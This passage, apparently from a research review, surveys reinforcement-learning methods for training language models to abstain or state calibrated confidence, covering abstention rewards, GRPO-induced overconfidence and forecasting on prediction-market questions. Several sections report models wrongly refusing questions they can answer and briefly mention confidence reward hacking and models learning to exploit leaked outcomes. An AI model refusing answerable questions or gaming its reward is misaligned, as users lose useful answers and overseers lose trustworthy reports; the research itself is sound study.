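Take the earlier group of 16 responses, with one correct guess, nine wrong answers and six abstentions. The correctness reward discouraged each abstention as much as each error. With a penalty of 1, the mean reward is (1 − 9)/16, or −0.5, and the advantages are:

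| Response | Samples | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | +1.5 | +2.45 |
| "I don't know" | 6 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.82 |
| Wrong answer | 9 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.82 |

Training now makes abstaining more probable and wrong answers less probable. The lucky guess still gets the largest boost, but the ten guesses have an average advantage of −0.3 before division, compared with +0.5 for abstaining.

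If seven of the ten attempts had been correct, the mean reward would have been +0.25, and each abstention would have had an advantage of −0.25. Training reinforces abstaining only when the group's mean reward is negative. With a penalty of 1, this happens when fewer than half of the attempts are correct. With a penalty of 3, even seven correct attempts out of ten give a negative mean, so training reinforces abstaining.

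Unlike a correctness reward, the three-valued reward provides a training signal even when no response is correct, as long as the model abstains at least once. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward is −1 and there is no signal.

### How many errors does it remove?

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with a penalty of 1 to train two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on factual questions from CRAG. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents, and a language model graded the answers.

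The table gives averages over the four test sets. The abstention rates are what remains after correct and wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | Correctness | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Llama, with documents | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |
| Llama, without documents | Correctness | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
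| Llama, without documents | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen, with documents | Correctness | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 49% |
| Qwen, with documents | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 72% |
| Qwen, without documents | Correctness | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen, without documents | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

For Llama with documents, the three-valued reward reduced correct answers by about 8 per 100 questions and wrong answers by 29. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly.

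This comparison is strong evidence about the effect of the reward, because both cases used the same models, questions and algorithm. The correctness reward nearly eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty and trained a separate model for each value in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 other problems from the set, with 16 samples per problem.

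| Training penalty | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and reduced the number of correct answers by less than 1 per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed only 2.5 more errors and reduced the number of correct answers by about 19.

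Training with a higher penalty for errors doesn't always produce the model that scores best when errors are penalized more heavily. If we subtract 5 points for each error in the table, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scores 56.4 per 100 problems, slightly more than the 55.7 of the model trained with a penalty of 5. At a penalty of 10, the model trained with that penalty is clearly best. The team chose which checkpoint of each model to report by its score on these same problems, so the results may be slightly too high.

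### Can one model serve different stakes?

Training with a fixed penalty gives a model a fixed tolerance for errors. Wei and colleagues found this when they changed the reward for abstaining on CRAG. With a reward of 0, Llama answered 56.6% of questions correctly and 19.4% wrongly. With a reward of 0.5, the figures were 50.5% and 15.8%. They prefer the first model because their main score subtracts one point for each error. If each error lost three points, the second model would score higher, with 3.1 points per 100 questions compared with −1.6 for the first.

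Training a separate model for each level of risk would be expensive. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one model for all of them. They drew a correctness threshold at random for each training problem, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, learned to abstain more often, but how often it abstained hardly depended on the threshold. It abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, where there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

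Mohamadi and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a single model with one of five penalties stated in each prompt. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, the model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained with the average penalty of 3.6.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1, subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.5 and +0.5. With a penalty of 9, it gives −4.5 and +4.5. The standard deviation is 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so after the division the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, and the size of the penalty no longer affects them.

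This happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. The penalty can still affect the advantages when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

Without the division, a few high-threshold questions can dominate the updates, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where t is the threshold. At t = 0.9 and b = 1, for example, a correct answer earns 0.1 and an error loses 0.9, instead of 1 and 9. Scaling every reward by the same factor doesn't change whether answering or abstaining is better. The team raises b from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties are large at first, while the model learns to respond to them, and smaller later.

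Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested on eight benchmarks. As the threshold requested in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is much better than a model that ignores the threshold, but still short of the requested 90%.

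The results also depend heavily on the subject. On AIME problems, accuracy among answered questions generally met the target, and at low thresholds the model withheld many wrong answers while keeping nearly all the correct ones. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the factual test, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for a model trained only for correctness. It made fewer errors there because it attempted fewer questions, but it was still poor at choosing which ones to attempt.

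Dividing by the standard deviation probably doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that leaves out this step, and their single model still responded only weakly. In experiments by He and colleagues, keeping b at 1 throughout training made the model ignore the threshold, so the size of the penalties early in training seems to matter too.

### Asking for a confidence instead of stating a threshold

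After their first method failed, Wu and colleagues had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. They trained it with the same reward as RLCR.

The team trained the model on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. It was 39.5% accurate and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 36.1% and 0.79 for a version trained only for correctness. With a cut-off at 50% confidence, the model trained with the new method gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one 78% of the time. GPT-5 did so 72% of the time, although it solved far more of the problems (68%).

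The team also reports that the skill transferred to SimpleQA, where the model's calibration error was about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This comparison makes the model look better than it was, because both were badly calibrated. The small model knew only 6% of the answers, yet with the same cut-off it made the right choice on just 54% of the questions. It must therefore have given a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 50% or more on at least 40% of all questions. That figure was about 80% before training, so the model did improve, but a user who relied on the cut-off would still have seen mostly false answers.

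### Why do some models stop answering?

Abstaining on every question earns a reward of 0. If a model would lose points on average by answering everything, its reward rises when it learns to abstain on every question, even though a model that never answers is useless.

A better policy would answer only the questions the model is likely to get right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why training may not find this policy. If the model answers a question with probability P, the update to its choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore learns very slowly to start again. Sampling adds to the problem because, when P is 0.001, about 98% of groups of 16 samples would contain no answers.

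A KL penalty, which developers often add to keep a model from drifting away from the starting model, does not prevent this. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on the decision to answer shrinks by the same factor as the reward signal.

The collapse also depends on the model using the same parameters for every question. Pressure to abstain on hard questions can therefore make the model less likely to answer easy ones too. If it could learn a separate decision for each question, it would abstain only on the hard ones.

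Che and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment that only removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model continued to answer the easy ones.

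A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, longer than most developers would wait, and then recovered, at least on most of the easy questions.

These experiments show that collapse can happen, but not how common it is. The team chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. The model also had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, before it could reason.

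The puzzle experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues fit the same account. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only about 10% by step 300. At the error rate of the model trained without a penalty, answering every puzzle would roughly break even with a penalty of 5 and lose heavily with a penalty of 10 or 20.

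TruthRL may have avoided collapse because its penalty for a wrong answer was only 1. Before training, the Llama model with documents answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly, so the average reward for answering was still slightly positive.

Che and colleagues also found that dividing by the standard deviation can have the opposite effect and make a model answer too often. When a group of 16 contains one attempt and 15 abstentions, the attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 if right and −3.87 if wrong, whatever the penalty. Training on such groups therefore favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 9 is meant to make the model abstain when that chance is below 90%, but in these groups training would reinforce an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

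### Which questions do models wrongly refuse?

Even without a collapse, a model can decline questions that it is able to answer. On one logic puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right in every attempt, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained 72% of the time. On another, the first model was right in 86% of attempts and the second always abstained. The abstentions on the first puzzle look like a loss of useful answers. Those on the second aren't clearly a mistake, because at that penalty a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 91%.

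Repeated sampling gives another estimate of this loss. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in total. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so roughly four in five abstentions became correct answers. Many of them seem to have resulted from an unlucky line of reasoning rather than a puzzle the model couldn't solve.

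The wording of the abstentions suggests the same thing. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the team examined, the model mentioned time or effort, such as "This is taking too long". Only 14% followed from reasoning that reached a contradiction or similar impasse. Some of this was probably due to the prompt, which included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model couldn't find a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. A model trained this way may learn to abstain when its reasoning gets long, which is only a rough sign that its answer would be wrong.

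A model can also learn to abstain on a kind of question, even when it could answer correctly. Wei and colleagues compared training with their three-valued reward to R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to training questions that it failed in all 256 attempts. After R-Tuning on factual questions, the Llama model abstained on 91.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%. It had solved 83% before training, so it is hard to explain the abstentions as caution about problems it couldn't do. The version trained with the three-valued reward abstained on only 2.7% of the same problems and solved 84.6%. Reinforcement learning may have helped because it penalises abstaining on questions that the model usually gets right, while R-Tuning only supplies examples to copy.

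### Can a model abstain from part of an answer?

If a model refuses to answer because one sentence of a long response is doubtful, the reader loses the rest of the response. Deleting only that sentence can leave a gap, especially in a mathematical proof, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a model to state its confidence in each step of its solution, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful steps.

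They had labels only for the final answer, not for individual steps, so they combined the steps' confidences into one number and applied the same reward as before. One version multiplied the confidences, and the other used the lowest. Suppose each of ten steps has a confidence of 80%. Their product is about 11%, which could be accurate for the whole solution even if 80% is too high for the faulty step. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model can report 11% overall only by giving at least one step 11%.

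On BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging each step, the AUROC was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with multiplication and 0.79 after training with the lowest value. This is promising because checking every step during training is expensive. But the calibration error was still 0.26 for the better version, and the steps came from maths solutions with a checkable final answer, whereas a biography has no single result to train on.

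Rewarding factual writing usually requires a judgement on each claim. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues in which the model gives its confidence in every sentence. A logarithmic score then compares that confidence with a judgement of whether the sentence is factually correct. This ties each confidence to the sentence it describes, but the judge's errors affect the reward.

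### Is abstaining better than giving a confidence?

Abstaining protects readers who ignore probabilities or never see them, but it also withholds information. A mechanic looking for a fault might want to hear about a cause with a 40% chance of being right, because checking it takes a minute. If the model gives the cause with a confidence number, the mechanic still hears about it, but the text then contains a statement that is more likely false than true.

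Direct comparisons don't settle whether it is easier to train a model to abstain or to state its confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model on MATH and withheld its answers when its stated confidence fell below the threshold set by the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 1, it did almost as well as the model trained to abstain, answering 87.3% of questions correctly and 7.4% wrongly, compared with 87.6% and 6.3% for the abstaining model. At a penalty of 10, both made few errors, but RLCR answered only 42.7% correctly, compared with 62.9% for the abstaining model.

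Much of that gap could come from coarse confidence numbers. He and colleagues found that their own RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 10 points. The threshold at a penalty of 10 is 91%, so any answer to which such a model gave 90% confidence would fall below it, however accurate those answers were. In their comparison across thresholds from 0 to 90%, the model trained to abstain had a higher average score than RLCR at 30 billion parameters (0.261 vs. 0.236) but a lower one at 4 billion (0.214 vs. 0.235).

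Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report a confidence, then withholding answers below a confidence threshold only when people use it. The model can't stop answering during training because it has no option to abstain. Their 7-billion-parameter model gave an answer above the threshold on 98% of questions, with an accuracy of 94%. However, they used a linear probe to read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so this result doesn't show that a confidence written as text would work as well.

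Withholding answers but letting users choose to reveal them would protect a casual reader without losing the information, though it would still fail on subjects where the model's confidence is wrong.

### What do developers disclose?

Researchers at large AI companies have published several of these methods. *TruthRL* has co-authors at Meta, and both attempts to make one model follow a stated threshold, by Wu and colleagues and by He and colleagues, came from teams at ByteDance. These experiments used open models and don't show how either company trains its public assistants.

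In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala recommended three-valued scoring but described the work as entirely theoretical. He didn't say which rewards OpenAI uses or how large any penalty is.

Test results can't show why GPT-5-mini and the Claude 4 models declined so many questions. A three-valued reward, fine-tuning on examples of refusals or a learned preference for caution could each explain it.

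## What happens when the outcome is a matter of chance?

A maths problem has one right answer, so if a model states 70% confidence in its solution, the uncertainty comes from the model's own limits, and a better model could state 100%. For many other useful questions, the available evidence doesn't determine the outcome. Two patients with the same records may respond differently to a drug, and the same headlines may come before a ceasefire or another year of war. The best possible forecast from that evidence might be 70%, and more reasoning can't justify raising it to 100%.

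Questions whose outcome is a matter of chance test outcome training more strictly. In RLCR, p is the probability that a checker accepts the model's own answer, so the model can change p by changing its answer. In a yes-or-no forecast, p is the probability that an event happens, and the model can't change it but can only output a number q. Confidence reward hacking isn't possible because there is no answer to get wrong on purpose, but the model also can't reduce the uncertainty by finding a better answer.

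If an event is 70% likely, a forecast of 90% gets a better Brier reward than an honest forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. The honest forecast has the higher average reward only because the 90% forecast scores much worse in the other three cases. An algorithm that shrinks those rarer, larger losses will therefore make the model overconfident, even if the reward is a proper scoring rule.

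### Random answers and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO does this. They first simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. They picked a hidden probability of "yes" for each category at random between 0 and 1, then used that probability to draw each answer in the category at random. Their "language model" was only a table that learned, for each category, how often to output each probability from 0.01 to 0.99. The reward was the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule.

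They compared four algorithms, all of which subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each response's reward. PPO gets its baseline from a second learned model, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the average reward of the other responses in the group, and GRPO uses the mean of the whole group. GRPO usually then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and the fourth algorithm was GRPO without this division.

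The second experiment used real data and the language model Qwen3-4B. In a CRISPR screen, biologists turn down one gene at a time in living cells and measure how the activity of other genes changes. The prompt contained the names of the altered gene and of 15 genes that mark a pattern of activity, and the model output a probability, from 1% to 99%, that altering the gene would strongly affect the pattern. Some of the uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge of biology rather than from chance, but the difficulty for training is the same because either result is possible given the prompt.

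| Algorithm | Simulation, ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Genes, ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Picking the likelier side is right about 75% of the time here, so 99% confidence is 24 points too high, which is the ECE in the table. Accuracy didn't suffer because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

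The size of the effect on the gene data is less certain than its direction. Bereket and Leskovec tested standard GRPO at the same point in training as the version without the division, although standard GRPO's reward on validation data had started to fall much earlier. Stopping its training before that fall would probably have produced a less overconfident model. They also balanced the data so that half of the cases had strong effects. Such effects are rare in practice, so even the well-calibrated models would overestimate the probability of a strong effect for a gene picked at random.

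### Why does dividing by the standard deviation cause overconfidence?

Suppose an event is 70% likely, and half of the responses in a group forecast 70% while the other half forecast 90%. The event either happens or it doesn't, so every response in the group has the same outcome. With the Brier reward, the numbers are:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
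| Reward for forecasting 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 90%, after subtracting the mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the group's rewards | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
| Advantage of 90%, after also dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

If training only subtracts the mean reward, the 90% forecast loses four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does. Its average advantage is slightly negative, so training correctly discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the gain is more frequent, training then encourages the overconfident forecast.

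Bereket and Leskovec derive the general case. Let r(q, 1) be the reward for forecast q if the event happens and r(q, 0) the reward if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same if it doesn't. For large groups, the average advantage under standard GRPO is approximately:

A(q) ≈ p × (r(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀

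If σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, the division only changes the size of the update. They are about equal when forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the division does little harm at first. But once most forecasts are above 0.5, a small difference between two forecasts changes the reward more when the event doesn't happen, so σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁. Dividing by σ₀ then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, which pushes forecasts higher and makes σ₀ larger still relative to σ₁. If most forecasts are below 0.5, the same process pushes them towards 0.

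If the forecasts are tightly clustered, the division cancels the slope of the scoring rule. This leaves an upward push proportional to p and a downward push proportional to 1 − p, so the net push is proportional to 2p − 1. The division has in effect turned the developer's proper reward into the improper reward −|q − a|, which also gives a net push proportional to 2p − 1 and favours forecasts of 0% or 100%.

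Without the division, GRPO's average advantage is the true advantage times (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, so the update is smaller but in the right direction. Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit how far one update can move the model. Even a very tight limit barely changed calibration in the simulation.

This bias arises because all the responses in a group share one outcome. On a maths problem, each response is right or wrong on its own, and the division rescales the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor. This bias is therefore a poor explanation for overconfidence in models trained on maths with a correctness reward.

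*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. It proves that, in large groups, the division makes the model aim for the wrong probabilities unless the rewards vary equally under every outcome. The error needn't be overconfidence. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the rewards vary twice as much under the first outcome as under either of the others. The division then halves the first outcome's weight, so the target becomes about 33%, 40% and 27%.

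They also tested the division on real forecasting questions, using GLM-4.5-Air, an open 106-billion-parameter model. With both the Brier and the logarithmic reward, the division made the model's probabilities steadily worse during training, while the accuracy of its top choice didn't change significantly. In these runs the forecasts did become too extreme. This strongly supports Bereket and Leskovec's explanation, because the model was much larger and the events were real.

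Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO can change the goal even without the division. Subtracting the group mean can have this effect when a response's reward depends on the other responses, as it does when developers reward variety. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of people's answers to opinion questions. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model give only the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected algorithm lowered the error to 0.08.

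### Training on prediction-market questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date when the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if the response contained no usable probability.

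The division made forecasts more extreme here too. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that outcome training can drive forecasts to extremes, and suggests stopping training early. That would limit the damage, but removing the division addresses this cause directly.

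The table gives results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Both trained models used the larger training set. ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
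| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models had lower calibration errors than o1, a much larger model. The evidence that they were more accurate is weaker. The seven combined forecasts beat o1 by a small but statistically significant margin, while the single GRPO model's lead wasn't significant. The market was far more accurate than any of them, and its lead over the best trained model (0.039) was larger than the improvement from training (0.025).

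The team also simulated a one-share bet on every question. The trained models made $52 and $54 on stakes of about $430, compared with $39 for o1. Even the untrained model made a profit, so the simulated prices may have been easier to beat than those a real trader would get.

### Open-ended questions and larger models

On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning still reaches the right answer about half the time, so the reward often reinforces it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. Language models wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles, and roughly 52,000 questions remained after filtering. The team trained Qwen3-8B to give an answer and a probability, using GRPO without its usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

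Because the model now chooses an answer, RLCR's weakness on hard questions returns. With the RLCR reward, the model answered "Unknown" and stated almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Chandak and colleagues added a second point for a correct answer. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right and the model states 5% confidence, this raises the average reward from 0.0025 to 0.0525. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy improved while the Brier score got no worse. Training on correctness alone gave a worse Brier score than always stating 0% confidence.

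On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the final model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI about 15 times its size. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA and two science and general-knowledge tests, none of which involve forecasting. So training on uncertain events seems to improve a model's calibration on other kinds of questions too.

Proper rewards with the same ideal forecast can still produce different models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with five of them on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news, again without the division. These are the results on 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved to yes:

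| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204, so all six models found useful information in the news. Training improved calibration much more than it improved the ability to tell which events would happen. The team did only one training run for most rewards, so the small differences between the best four may be due to luck.

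A method that needs less computation might achieve much of this gain. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing this kind of training with an external calibrator, which adjusts a model's probabilities after the model has stated them, and giving both the same data and computing budget. Turtel and colleagues' comparison doesn't include an external calibrator.

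Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for its own evidence. On 230 later events, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. These Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they aren't comparable with the scores for yes-or-no questions above. The market crowd still did better than every model they tested.

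When the original and trained models both used the articles that the original model had found, the trained model's Brier score was better by 0.060. Giving the trained model its own articles instead improved its score by another 0.014. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities better, not from finding better evidence. More than half of the 0.060 advantage remained when neither model saw any articles, so some of it came from a general change in how the model assigns probabilities.

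### How do researchers keep the outcome hidden?

Nearly all this training uses events that have already happened. If the outcome leaks into the model or its prompt, the model can learn to look up the answer instead of forecasting it.

One source of leakage is pretraining. All of Ye and colleagues' forecast dates come after their model's public release, so it can't have read about the outcomes during pretraining. Chandak and colleagues had a weaker safeguard for training, because they trained on events up to April 2025, the month Qwen3 came out. Their test events all came later.

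News searches can also leak outcomes, because publishers update old articles and search engines rank pages using later information. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly news archives and allowed only articles from at least a month before the outcome. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues relied on a search service's dates, so they used OpenAI's o3 to look for test questions whose headlines contained later information and removed those questions.

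A question can give away its answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer's exact words, even though the instructions forbade this. They had a model rewrite the questions and discarded any that still contained the answer. When they trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model got worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for such clues.

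A subtler leak comes from choosing only questions with known outcomes. Suppose a researcher collects data in June and finds a resolved question about whether something will happen before December. It probably resolved early because the event happened, so a model could learn to predict yes for questions with distant deadlines. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 paper avoids this in its test set by including only questions due to close before the team collected the data.

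The team also trained on the questions in date order and used each one only once, because a second pass let the model memorise outcomes and overfit severely.

### Slow, single and linked outcomes

A checker can grade a maths answer in seconds, but a question about next year's election takes a year to resolve. Using past events avoids the wait, but they become less useful as new models come out whose training data covers them. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead has a model forecast open questions and rewards it when they resolve. The outcomes can't leak because they don't exist yet, but training has to wait for them.

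Ye and colleagues had the model forecast each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts. Compared with using one date per event, this improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626, and it helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But the extra forecasts don't add any outcomes, so an outcome that surprises everyone penalises sensible forecasts of that event on every date.

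Each event happens only once, so nobody can observe its true probability. We can only check whether, of many events forecast at 70%, about 70% happened. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis, sometimes uses market prices in place of the unknown probability. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but a model trained to match them would also learn the market's mistakes.

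Even a large group of forecasts gives only a rough check of a model's calibration. If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the share that happens has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so a model that is overconfident by 5 points could easily look well calibrated.

Real events are often linked, which makes the check much weaker. One ceasefire could settle questions about oil prices, sanctions and an election. If each pair of outcomes among those 100 events has a correlation of just 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 21 points, and the 100 questions provide only about as much information as five independent ones. Training has the same problem, since a model could learn a general lesson from a single surprise that affected many questions.

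The published margins of error account for only part of this. Ye and colleagues treat all the forecasts about one event as a single unit, and Turtel and colleagues' 2026 study does the same with repeated forecasts on one question. This grouping doesn't account for links between different events, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported intervals. Testing on a longer period would help more than adding questions about the same few months, because it would include more independent causes.

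## Does good calibration show that a model tracks the truth?

A base model learns to predict what people write. If 80% of the texts that discuss a false claim assert it, a model that perfectly matched those texts would also assert it about 80% of the time. An outcome reward instead favours the answer that a checker accepts, however many people believe something else. This suggests the hypothesis that next-word training ties a model's answers and confidence to what people say, while outcome training ties them to what is true.

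A model can get a perfect ECE on a test by always stating its average accuracy, so RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is not enough to show that the model tracks the truth.

If a model tracks the truth, it should be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, even when they answer the same question. This should also hold on subjects outside the training data, and the model shouldn't be highly confident in two answers that contradict each other. Where the checker makes mistakes, the model's confidence should match the facts rather than the checker's verdict. The hypothesis that the model tracks the truth would look wrong if its confidence depended only on the average success rate in training, the type of question or the checker's quirks.

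### Can training connect a model to the world?

Philosophers have debated a related question since 1990, when Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same about language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They argue that an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, even indirectly, and acquired the function of doing so through learning or selection.

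They think that training on text can meet the first condition because the world shapes what people write, just as most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them. The second condition is harder to meet through next-word prediction, which succeeds or fails only on the next word. They argue that RLHF can meet it when raters judge truthfulness, because success then depends on the facts. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say more generally that fine-tuning for accuracy preserves internal states that help the model produce true answers. They add, more tentatively, that text prediction may be enough in areas such as board games, where keeping track of the position helps predict the next move.

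This argument may fit outcome rewards even better than RLHF, because in RLHF a falsehood can score well if raters believe it. In maths, a checker scores the answers instead of raters, although people usually wrote the reference answers. In forecasting, the score depends on what actually happened.

But Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is about whether a model's states refer to the world, and they say in a footnote that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to it. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed predator, but they still represent predators. A badly overconfident model could meet both conditions too.

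Others doubt even the claim about reference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of the blog post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is a reasonable objection to claims about understanding, but the truth-tracking hypothesis requires only that a language model track the truth as a thermometer tracks temperature.

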